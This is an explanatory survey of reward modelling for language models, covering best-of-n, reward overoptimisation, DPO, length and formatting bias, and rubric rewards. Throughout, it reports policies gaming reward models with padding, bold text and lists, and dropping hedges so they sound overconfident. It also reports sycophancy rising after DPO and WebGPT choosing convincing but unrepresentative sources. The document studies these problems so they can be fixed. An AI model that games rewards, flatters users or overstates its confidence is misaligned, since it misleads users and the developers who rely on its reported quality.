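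The reward model learned only from the raters' overall verdict, which the researchers reduced to better, worse or equally good. For ties, they trained it to give each answer a 50% probability of being preferred. They also tried training it to predict some of the raters' other judgments, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. Two raters agreed on the overall verdict 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other preferred an answer.

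The best system used a method called best-of-n. For each question, the imitation-trained model browsed and answered 64 times, and the reward model picked the answer with the highest score. Raters preferred these answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. Imitation alone would not normally exceed 50%, although a model might do so by avoiding individual writers' mistakes. The comparison was also uneven, because the model had 64 attempts at each question and the demonstrator had one.

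Raters preferred the model's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, Nakano and colleagues removed the references and hired new raters, who received only brief instructions. The researchers put less weight on this result, partly because the model's answers and the Reddit answers differ in style and many ELI5 questions get only a few careless replies.

Checking claims against references also rewards a model for finding sources that raters will accept. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages a model to pick convincing references even when these do not fairly represent the evidence. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT relied on an unreliable source and replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

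### Choosing among answers or changing the model

Best-of-n uses the reward model to choose among a model's answers without changing the model, while reinforcement learning uses it to train the model further. Raters preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to single answers from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning instead of best-of-64, the rate was only 58%. By the formula above, these rates correspond to score gains of about 0.75 and 0.32.

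Nakano and colleagues offer several explanations, which they did not test separately. Best-of-64 uses far more computation on each question, and simply having many attempts may help. A model can't predict which web pages will be useful, but with 64 attempts it can visit many more sites and evaluate the results afterwards. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-n, so its scores may have been less reliable for the unfamiliar text that reinforcement learning produced. Finally, researchers must tune settings for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-n.

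Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n added little to best-of-n alone. Both methods exploit the same reward model, including its errors, and reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, so best-of-n has less variety to choose from. Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage because it uses most of its compute during training, while best-of-64 has to generate 64 answers for every question.

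The two methods also move different distances from the starting model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the Kullback–Leibler divergence for best-of-n as

log n − (n − 1) / n

For n = 64 this is about 3.2. WebGPT's largest model had reached about 12 when the researchers stopped its reinforcement learning, so it had drifted nearly four times as far but gained less than half as much.

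To measure what happens as this drift continues, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised answers against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

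best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α / 2β, and sampling more answers after that makes the chosen one worse on average. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern with human raters. Under heavy optimisation, their reward model eventually favoured the summaries that people liked less.

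In these experiments, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-n, so the WebGPT result does not show that best-of-n is generally better. That result may have more to do with one reward model and the answers used to train it.

More comparisons make a reward model safer to optimise against, but the returns diminish quickly. With fewer than about 2,000, Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for an idealised version of the problem. With M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

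√(the smaller of log M and K)

Under this law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but multiplies the gain by only about 1.4. The law also implies that developers should let a model drift further only as log M grows.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the law handles data, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large reward model. The square root of log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. It fitted far better than M or the square root of M, but log M fitted nearly as well. Nobody has yet checked the law with comparisons made by people.

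### What one score hides

A single score for a long answer does not show what was good or bad about it. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. A model's answer first says that it takes longer, which is false, and then explains that water boils at a lower temperature there, which is true. An ordinary reward model might give the whole answer a score of −0.35, and reinforcement learning would then make the true sentence less likely along with the false one.

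Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, uses three reward models, each trained to detect one kind of fault:

- **Relevance:** irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, scored for each part of a sentence
- **Factuality:** claims that are false or that the supplied passages do not support, scored for each sentence
- **Completeness:** missing information, scored once for the whole answer

The relevance and factuality models give +1 for a segment without errors and −1 for a segment with errors. The training software multiplies each score by a weight and applies the result at the end of the segment. With a weight of 0.5 for factuality, the false sentence about boiling water receives −0.5 and the true one +0.5.

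Wu and colleagues collected two kinds of human feedback on a model's answers to ambiguous factual questions with supporting passages. They started with a small model trained to imitate 1,000 human answers, and had workers mark the faults in its answers to about 2,850 other questions. The same group of workers also compared whole answers, so that the researchers could train a conventional reward model. Marking faults and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question.

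The conventional reward model predicted people's choices only 57.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The completeness model chose the more complete answer 70.9% of the time. People apparently find it easier to judge one property consistently than to weigh several at once.

The fine-grained system's answers were also somewhat better. Workers judged them more complete than the conventional system's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Overall, workers preferred the fine-grained system in 30.5% of cases and the conventional one in 24.5%. Both systems made fewer factual errors than the imitation-trained model, but the conventional one wrote more irrelevant or repetitive text than that model did.

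Separate scores also show where the goals conflict. When the researchers halved the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became almost 50% longer, more complete and more factual, but less focused. Removing the relevance model made the policy copy large parts of the passages. Without the factuality model, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts. With a conventional reward model, the raters' preferences settle these trade-offs implicitly.

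The relevance model's mistakes mostly involved background information. In a sample of 20, it rejected related material that people accepted or accepted material that people considered irrelevant. Xu and colleagues' annotators also struggled to separate an answer from its auxiliary information, so dividing up the score does not remove the disagreement about how much context a question needs. The human-written answers in this dataset average about 65 words, half the length of a typical ELI5 answer, and most of the questions ask for facts rather than explanations of how something works.

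### Building comparisons from stated principles

Another way to control what a reward model learns is to construct pairs in which one answer is better for a known reason. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, began with votes on 905,000 Stack Exchange posts. Votes are a rough guide to usefulness, but people vote for many reasons, and early popularity attracts more votes. The researchers therefore added several kinds of constructed pair:

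| Principle | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | An answer to the question | A popular answer to a related question |
| Grounding | ChatGPT's answer with relevant web passages | ChatGPT's answer without them |
| Truthfulness | The original answer | A copy in which a model has made the facts wrong but believable |
| Quality of evidence | An answer based on relevant passages | An answer based on irrelevant ones |
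| Thoroughness | A combination of the two top-voted answers | An answer with fewer votes than either |

In the relevance pairs, the rejected answers are often well written and about the right length, so the reward model has to assess whether they address the question. Before training, the researchers had people check a sample of each kind of pair and discarded any kind in which people chose the intended answer less than 70% of the time.

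Rosset and colleagues then compared their models' preferences with people's on 500 difficult research questions. A model trained only on votes agreed with the human majority 38.3% of the time, worse than guessing. The researchers think it had learned the style of forum posts and scored answers written by language models lower. A model trained on all the principles reached 66.8% with only 220 million parameters. GPT-4 reached 65.4% and judged another 8.9% of the pairs to be ties, so the two were roughly level.

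The small model did much worse on WebGPT's comparisons, which were not in its training data. It picked the preferred answer 58.1% of the time, while always picking the longer answer would have been right 56.7% of the time. An open reward model that had been trained on WebGPT's comparisons reached 76.5%. Principles can correct particular blind spots, but they did not cover everything WebGPT's raters were judging. The model still gives a single score, and Rosset and colleagues did not use it to train a policy.

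### Using comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective described earlier, score − β × log(p / q), where p and q are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to an answer. The ideal policy for this objective is

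p = q × e^(score / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because it requires a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can be rearranged to recover the score from the policy:

score = β log(p / q) + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Substituting this expression into the reward-model loss gives

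DPO loss = −log σ(β log(p_preferred / q_preferred) − β log(p_rejected / q_rejected))

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as it was at the start and the rejected answer one-twentieth as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are about 3 and −3, so the implied lead is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, which corresponds to a 65% chance that a rater would choose the preferred answer. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the change is larger when the policy currently ranks the rejected answer higher.

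DPO is much simpler to run because the model doesn't write new answers during training. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did as well as or better than reinforcement learning at summarising and at single replies in a dialogue. However, it learns only from the answers already in the dataset, and the model can still overfit to those preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described DPO and related methods. Adding a correction for length did not solve the problem.

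### Who makes the comparisons now

Developers still buy human comparisons but disclose little about them. According to Lambert, a small contract with a data company might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks. Raters typically choose a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and developers often reduce this to a simple choice, as OpenAI did for WebGPT. Some applications also show users two answers and ask which they prefer. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully public human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The mix of human and AI judgments used to train the latest models is unknown.

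Open projects have gone much further in replacing human judges. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks the DPO data down into 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged, 10,000 pairs from longer conversations, and another 125,000 that neither a person nor a model judged. In the unjudged pairs, the preferred answer always comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a model about a fiftieth of its size. This technique comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which holds that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is especially good.

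This is cheap, but it teaches whatever distinguishes the larger model's answers, whether or not people want it. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was more than twice as likely to agree with users sycophantically. Training on the pairs that the GPT model judged produced less of this behaviour than the unjudged pairs did.

Amazon's researchers likewise commissioned no new human annotation for Rufus-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, *Rufus-Air*, 2026). They trained the model on a preference reward in the last of eight stages because they considered that reward the easiest to exploit. This stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test judged by a language model, from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult requests and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

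Research on this method now often replaces human raters with a language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a 235-billion-parameter model to label answers for both reward models and DPO. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a single "gold-standard judge" provides every preference label. Such experiments can show how well a model learns the judge's preferences, but not whether people share them.

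People and language models that compare the same answers tend to agree on which model's answers are better, but not on how often there is a difference. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small blind comparison of a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. The majority of four language-model judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. For the human majority, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%, with ties in the remaining 41% or so. Excluding ties, both groups favoured the trained model in more than four out of five cases. The human raters were not experts, however, and may have missed real differences.

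Human choices can also be less stable than the reward-model formula assumes. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences, and language-model judges tested for the same weakness relied on superficial cues. Reward models trained on the altered labels showed no visible change on the standard measures, so a developer watching only those measures would have missed the problem.

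## When reward models mistake length for quality

People who compare two answers tend to choose the longer one. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between the answers of two unnamed chatbots. The chosen answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. The voters often had good reason, since a longer answer has room to explain the mechanism, give an example and cover the exceptions.

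A reward model can detect length much more easily than a correct account of a mechanism. Adding a little to the score for every extra sentence helps it predict which answer was preferred, so training strengthens the link between length and score. Length and quality mostly go together in ordinary answers, but a policy can make an answer longer without making it better. If restating an explanation and improving it both raise the score, the policy will learn to restate, because that takes no extra knowledge.

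*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents two answers to why leaves change colour in autumn. The first explains in two sentences that plants stop making chlorophyll as daylight decreases, which makes other pigments visible. The second runs to several paragraphs with phrases in bold, and credits the colours to an "autumn hormone" that scientists have supposedly discovered. FsfairX, an open reward model, scored the true answer −3.0468 and the false one −3.0312. The false answer therefore scored slightly higher, when it should have scored clearly lower.

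### How much of the improvement is length

Researchers had noticed since at least 2020 that reinforcement learning makes answers longer, but had mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues were the first to study systematically how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from length. They trained reward models and policies, all based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, on three sets of comparisons between answers. In WebGPT, people chose the better answer. In Stack, votes on Stack Exchange determined which answer was better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one of them after being told, for example, to be unhelpful.

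To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted answers from before and after reinforcement learning by length, into bins 20 tokens wide. They measured how much the average score rose within each bin, then averaged these gains, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Dividing this average by the total gain gives the share of the improvement that remains at equal length.

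| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer won in the training data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the score gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, the only one of the three datasets with human judgments of long explanations, almost all the gain in reward came from longer answers. The estimate that 2% came from other improvements is rough, because training changed answer lengths so much that few length bins contained both old and new answers. That share rose to 15% when the researchers kept the model closer to its starting point. Stack's higher figure is also hard to interpret, because its answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

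Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether and scored each answer as

1 − |length / target length − 1|

This reward is highest at the target length and ignores content. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with a real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may favour length, but that bias can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add content to reach the target length.

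The longer answer won only 55.7% of the comparisons in the WebGPT data, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. Singhal and colleagues followed individual comparisons through training and found that the model learned little from most of them. It became confident mainly on a small set of easy ones, in which the longer answer had usually won. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) tested 4,000 sampled outputs on a reward model trained on another dataset and found the same strong link between length and score.

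Newer reward models have not ended the problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, with a reward model from 2025. Standard reinforcement learning lengthened its average answer on Arena-Hard from 1,171 tokens to 2,343 and raised its score from 77.2 to 90.6. When they rescaled the reward by relative length, the score reached 92.8 and answers averaged 1,178 tokens, about the same as before training. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, standard training lowered the score on another test, AlpacaEval, from 40.1 to 33.9 while answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993.

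### Taking length out of the reward model

Developers can restrain the policy or repair the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tried several restraints, including removing long outputs from training and strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Answers still became longer than the starting model's, and a direct penalty on length made training fail on two of the three datasets.

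The simplest fix is to balance the comparisons by length. Suppose the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer in 500 comparisons and 20 tokens shorter in 300. The developer deletes 200 of the first kind, so that a 20-token difference no longer predicts which answer is preferred, and repeats this for every other difference in length. On Stack, this eliminated the correlation between score and length. The policy then wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and the judges preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the balanced reward model predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, and on RLCD it remained almost as biased as before. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) generates new pairs that separate the quality of the content from its wordiness, instead of deleting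 comparisons.

*ODIN* (2024) keeps all the data and gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score and a length score. Their sum has to predict people's choices in the usual way. Training also lowers

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

The first term pushes the quality score to be unrelated to length, and the second pushes the length score to follow length as closely as possible. The length score therefore captures whatever length can explain. Developers discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score alone. At equal average length, policies trained this way did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

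### Adjusting the scores afterwards

A developer who cannot retrain the reward model can correct its scores instead. Shinoda and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.001 per character. In the autumn leaves example, the false answer scores 0.0156 higher than the other answer. An extra 16 characters would be enough for the penalty to reverse the ranking, and the false answer is hundreds of characters longer.

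A fixed penalty per character is accurate only if each extra character inflates the score by the same amount. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) instead uses locally weighted regression to estimate the usual score for answers of about a given length, then subtracts the part of the score that length accounts for. This raised 33 reward models' results on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, by an average of 3.11 points.

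The same reasoning applies to judges. AlpacaEval has a language model compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and reports the chatbot's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit the judge's choices with

P(chatbot's answer wins) = σ(model + c × tanh(d / s) + question)

where σ is again the logistic function, d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The first term represents the chatbot's general strength, and the last how hard the particular instruction is for it. The tanh function flattens out, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. Once they have fitted the formula, they set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities. This gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the chatbot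 would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. Its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Controlling for length also brought the ranking of chatbots closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. But it removes any benefit associated with length, including that of an extra paragraph that explained something.

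### Rescaling within a group of answers

The method that Li and colleagues used on Qwen3-8B works inside reinforcement learning. In a common form of such training, the policy writes a group of answers to each question, and an update favours those that score above the group's average. Li and colleagues first convert each score to a number between 0 and 1, by comparing the answer with a reference answer, and then calculate

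new reward = score / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

They set α to 0.33. Suppose the policy writes three answers to why bread goes stale. The first says only that starch changes as bread cools, the second explains how, and the third adds two paragraphs that repeat the second. The answers average 400 tokens.

| Answer | Tokens | Score | Calculation | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
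| Brief | 200 | 0.60 | 0.60 / 1.165 | 0.515 |
| Explained | 400 | 0.80 | 0.80 / 1.33 | 0.602 |
| Padded | 600 | 0.85 | 0.85 / 1.495 | 0.569 |

Before the adjustment, the padded answer was furthest above the group average, so training would have favoured it most. Afterwards, the explained answer ranks first and the padded answer is barely above the new average of 0.562. The padded answer would need a score of about 0.90 to rank first. The brief answer still ranks last, because being short doesn't make up for leaving out the explanation.

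Subtracting a penalty works less well than division because it rewards the policy for brevity regardless of quality. With division, halving an average-length answer adds about 0.09 to the reward if its score is 0.80, but only 0.01 if its score is 0.10. When Li and colleagues tried subtracting penalties of several strengths, the policy quickly shortened its answers and their quality fell.

The value of α matters too. Li and colleagues chose the largest value at which an answer with the group's top score and average length would almost always earn at least the average reward. In the example, that answer would get 0.85 / 1.33, or 0.64, above the average of 0.562. When they raised α to 1, answers became much shorter but were only slightly better than the starting model's.

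### Stating the length in the request

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that a question often has no single right length, though all these remedies assume one. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop. The paper proposes stating a length limit in the instruction and training the model to obey it.

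The training pairs come from existing comparisons. If people preferred a 300-word answer to a 180-word one, the method makes two copies of that pair. One adds a limit of 310 words, which both answers meet, so the longer answer still wins. The other adds a limit between the two lengths, such as 240 words, so the longer answer loses. If people preferred the shorter answer, it wins in both copies. Models trained on these pairs with DPO broke fewer limits and won more comparisons than existing models. One existing model, GPT-4 Turbo, exceeded the limit 49% of the time in a test where the limit was the length of the shortest answer from three leading models.

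A developer can set a length limit when users don't, because the developer knows where the answer will appear and how much room there is. Within that limit, a question about jellyfish and one about the boiling point of water may still need answers of very different lengths.

### When the question needs a long answer

One objection to length corrections is that raters sometimes choose the longer answer because they want more explanation. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* by counting errors on WebGPT's comparisons separately for pairs where raters chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one.

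| Reward model | Errors when raters chose the longer answer | Errors when raters chose the shorter answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 19% | 64% | 62.2% |
| Balanced data | 44% | 37% | 59.1% |
| Separate length score, discarded | 45% | 39% | 57.9% |
| Length score weighted by question | 30% | 47% | 63.2% |

Both standard corrections more than doubled the errors on the first kind of pair and lowered overall accuracy. The last row shows Bu and colleagues' own method, which keeps the length score and adds a third output, computed from the question alone, that sets how much length should count. A policy trained with this reward model wrote 228 tokens on average, compared with 261 for the uncorrected policy. GPT-4o preferred its answers 37% of the time and the uncorrected policy's 28%. The policy trained on balanced data wrote only 125 tokens, and GPT-4o preferred its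 answers 25% of the time and the uncorrected policy's 45%.

Bu and colleagues call the first kind of pair "length-sensitive" only because the longer answer won. A rater may have chosen it for its accuracy, or without reading closely. The table shows that reward models with the corrections no longer predict many human choices, but some of those choices probably reflected the bias that the corrections were meant to remove. The advantage of weighting by question also disappeared with two other base models, where that method predicted people's choices slightly less well than no correction.

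Shinoda and colleagues found a sharper trade-off in a test that varies the style of answers. The regression method raised FsfairX's accuracy from 50% to 80% when the worse answer was more elaborate, but lowered it from 88% to 60% when the better answer was more elaborate. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%.

Some recent reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer more than twice as long. An older model favoured the long correct answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove length bias, chose a wrong answer over a correct one more often when the correct one was long. The five included the reward model that had doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers in Li and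 colleagues' experiment, so a test on mathematics may be a poor guide to how a reward model treats length in open-ended questions.

### When one shortcut replaces another

A length penalty leaves a reward model's other biases in place, and the policy can learn to exploit those instead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But when the model had to answer trivia questions in its own words, its accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. Its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse predictor of whether its answers were right.

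Without the length penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. This is probably because expressions of doubt add words and lower the reward model's score, so a policy under pressure to be brief can improve on both counts by dropping them. Fein and colleagues found that reward models picked the correct answer 22.6% less often on average if it began with an admission of uncertainty. This result comes from one small model and one reward model, but few researchers would have caught the problem elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found none that had been tested for whether the trained policy became more confident.

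Formatting can also bias judgements of quality. Zhang and colleagues made pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature, such as bold text. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%. A reward model can pick up such a bias from very little data. When pairs that favoured lists made up 0.7% of the training set, one reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. DPO then amplified the effect. Even with labels from a reward model whose training data contained none of these patterns, the policy used more bold text and lists than before.

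Removing some biases can make a formatting bias worse. Zhang and colleagues tested FsfairX after other researchers had retrained it on data designed to correct several known faults. Its preference for bold text had fallen from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists had risen from 68.5% to 84%. This result concerns a reward model, not a policy. Lamparth and colleagues showed a shift in a policy, but it was towards overconfidence. No comparable experiment here shows a length penalty driving a policy to use bold text or extra paragraphs.

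### Telling useful length from padding

To judge a single answer, a practitioner can ask what the reader would lose if a passage were removed. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) divided the text of 500 chatbot responses into six categories: the minimal answer, helpful additions, explanation, conversational remarks, repetition and irrelevant text. The minimal answer made up about 42% of the text and irrelevant text about 18%. The questions were factual, so the paper could treat explanation as optional. For a "why" question, the explanation is the answer, and leaving out a step in the mechanism is a fault. Repetition, irrelevant text and offers of further help are padding for both kinds of question. Helpful additions are harder to judge, for the same reason that Xu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about auxiliary information.

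To test a reward model, a developer can take an answer with a missing step and write two longer versions, one that adds the step and one that restates what is already there. Only the first should score higher than the original. A third version, which adds an incorrect step, can show whether the reward model is responding to the content or to the appearance of an explanation.

The correlation between score and length can mislead a developer who calculates it across all questions at once. When Lamparth and colleagues applied the regression method to five reward models, the average size of this correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four stronger models now scored longer answers lower, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. Developers should measure the correlation among answers to the same question, because both best-of-n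 and group-based reinforcement learning choose among such answers.

After training, the developer can compare old and new answers of similar length, as Singhal and colleagues did, and look separately at questions where raters had wanted more and questions where they had wanted less. The developer also needs to check the accuracy, stated confidence and formatting of answers the trained policy writes itself, since a benchmark of ready-made answers can't show what the policy has learned to write. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models. They prove that the same correction to the same reward model can succeed with one starting model and do harm with another, even when all benchmark scores are identical.

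## Scoring an answer against a checklist written for the question

A reward model learns what people prefer without anyone stating it, which is how it comes to favour length or bold text. Developers can instead list what a good answer to a particular question should contain and score answers against those points.

Unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, an explanation has no single correct string for a program to check. One good account of why bread goes stale might say that starch "crystallises", and another that its molecules "line up again". They might also order their points differently or use different examples. If one were the reference answer, a measure of shared wording such as ROUGE-L would give the other a lower score for these differences.

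A rubric replaces the correct string with a list of criteria for a good answer. Each criterion is narrow enough for a judge, usually a language model, to decide whether an answer meets it, however the answer is worded.

### From criteria to a reward

Training with rubrics works as follows:

1. A person or a language model writes criteria for a question and gives each one a weight.
2. The policy writes several answers to the question.
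3. A judge marks every answer on every criterion.
4. The training software combines each answer's marks into one reward.
5. An update makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Developers usually write the criteria before training starts. To combine the marks, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted sum:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

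Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria a question has. If the only criterion is that the final number is correct, the formula reduces to the automatic check used for mathematics.

Gunjal and colleagues sort criteria into four categories, with weights of 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall". A pitfall criterion describes a mistake that a good answer avoids, so an answer earns the credit by not making it. A short rubric for the question of why bread goes stale could use the same weights. Consider two answers:

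- **Answer A:** Baking breaks up the orderly structure of the starch in flour. As the loaf cools and sits, the starch slowly forms crystals again, and these make the crumb firm. It happens even in a sealed bag.
- **Answer B:** Bread goes stale mainly because it dries out. Water evaporates from the crumb and leaves it hard, and the starch also crystallises. Keep the loaf in a bag, and warm a stale slice in the oven to soften it.

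| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that starch crystallises after baking | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that the crystals make the crumb firm | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains that baking had broken up the starch's structure | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Mentions that warming stale bread softens it | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids blaming staleness mainly on drying out | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | 3.6 / 3.9 = 0.92 | 1.3 / 3.9 = 0.33 |

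The answers are about the same length, and both sound like explanations. The rubric separates them because only answer A gives the mechanism.

Answer B gets full marks on the first criterion for mentioning crystals in passing. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* allows partial credit in such cases by having the judge choose between "yes", "part" and "no", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. A weighted sum also lets minor points make up for a missing essential one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion.

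### Comparing several answers to the same question

Most of the systems described here update the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics. In GRPO, the reward that an answer has to beat is the average for the policy's answers to the same question. The software calculates each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

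Suppose the policy wrote answers A and B along with two others that scored 0.74 and 0.49. The four scores have an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.23.

| Reward | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 (A) | 1.32 | Much more likely |
| 0.74 | 0.54 | More likely |
| 0.49 | −0.59 | Less likely |
| 0.33 (B) | −1.27 | Much less likely |

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training still makes answer B's correct advice about warming the bread less likely along with its errors. Wu and colleagues' fine-grained rewards were meant to solve this problem. The judge's marks show which criteria an answer met, but the software loses this information when it adds them up.

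Only differences in reward within the group affect the update. A criterion that all the answers meet, or that none of them meet, adds the same amount to every reward and so has no effect. If all the rewards are equal, the policy learns nothing from the question. A criterion is therefore useful only if some of the policy's current answers meet it and others don't.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. If the four rewards had been ten times closer together, the advantages would have been the same, even though the judge's scores barely differed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* omits this division.

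### What Rubrics as Rewards found

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions, which came with reference answers. From these answers, GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, wrote the science ones, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

A rubric can contain much more than the reference answer. For example, one question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. The reference answer is a single sentence that names ethanol. The rubric also requires an explanation that ethanol is polar and benzene is not, and has five other criteria. The reference answer could be used to check the conclusion, but the standard for the explanation came from o3-mini.

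The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, with GRPO on 16 answers per question, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared five ways of calculating the reward:

- **Direct score:** the judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric.
- **Reference score:** the judge rates it from 1 to 10 after seeing the reference answer.
- **Generic rubric:** the judge applies the same criteria to every question, such as whether the answer is concise.
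- **Explicit rubric:** the judge marks each of the question's own criteria, and the software calculates the weighted sum.
- **Implicit rubric:** the judge sees the question's whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

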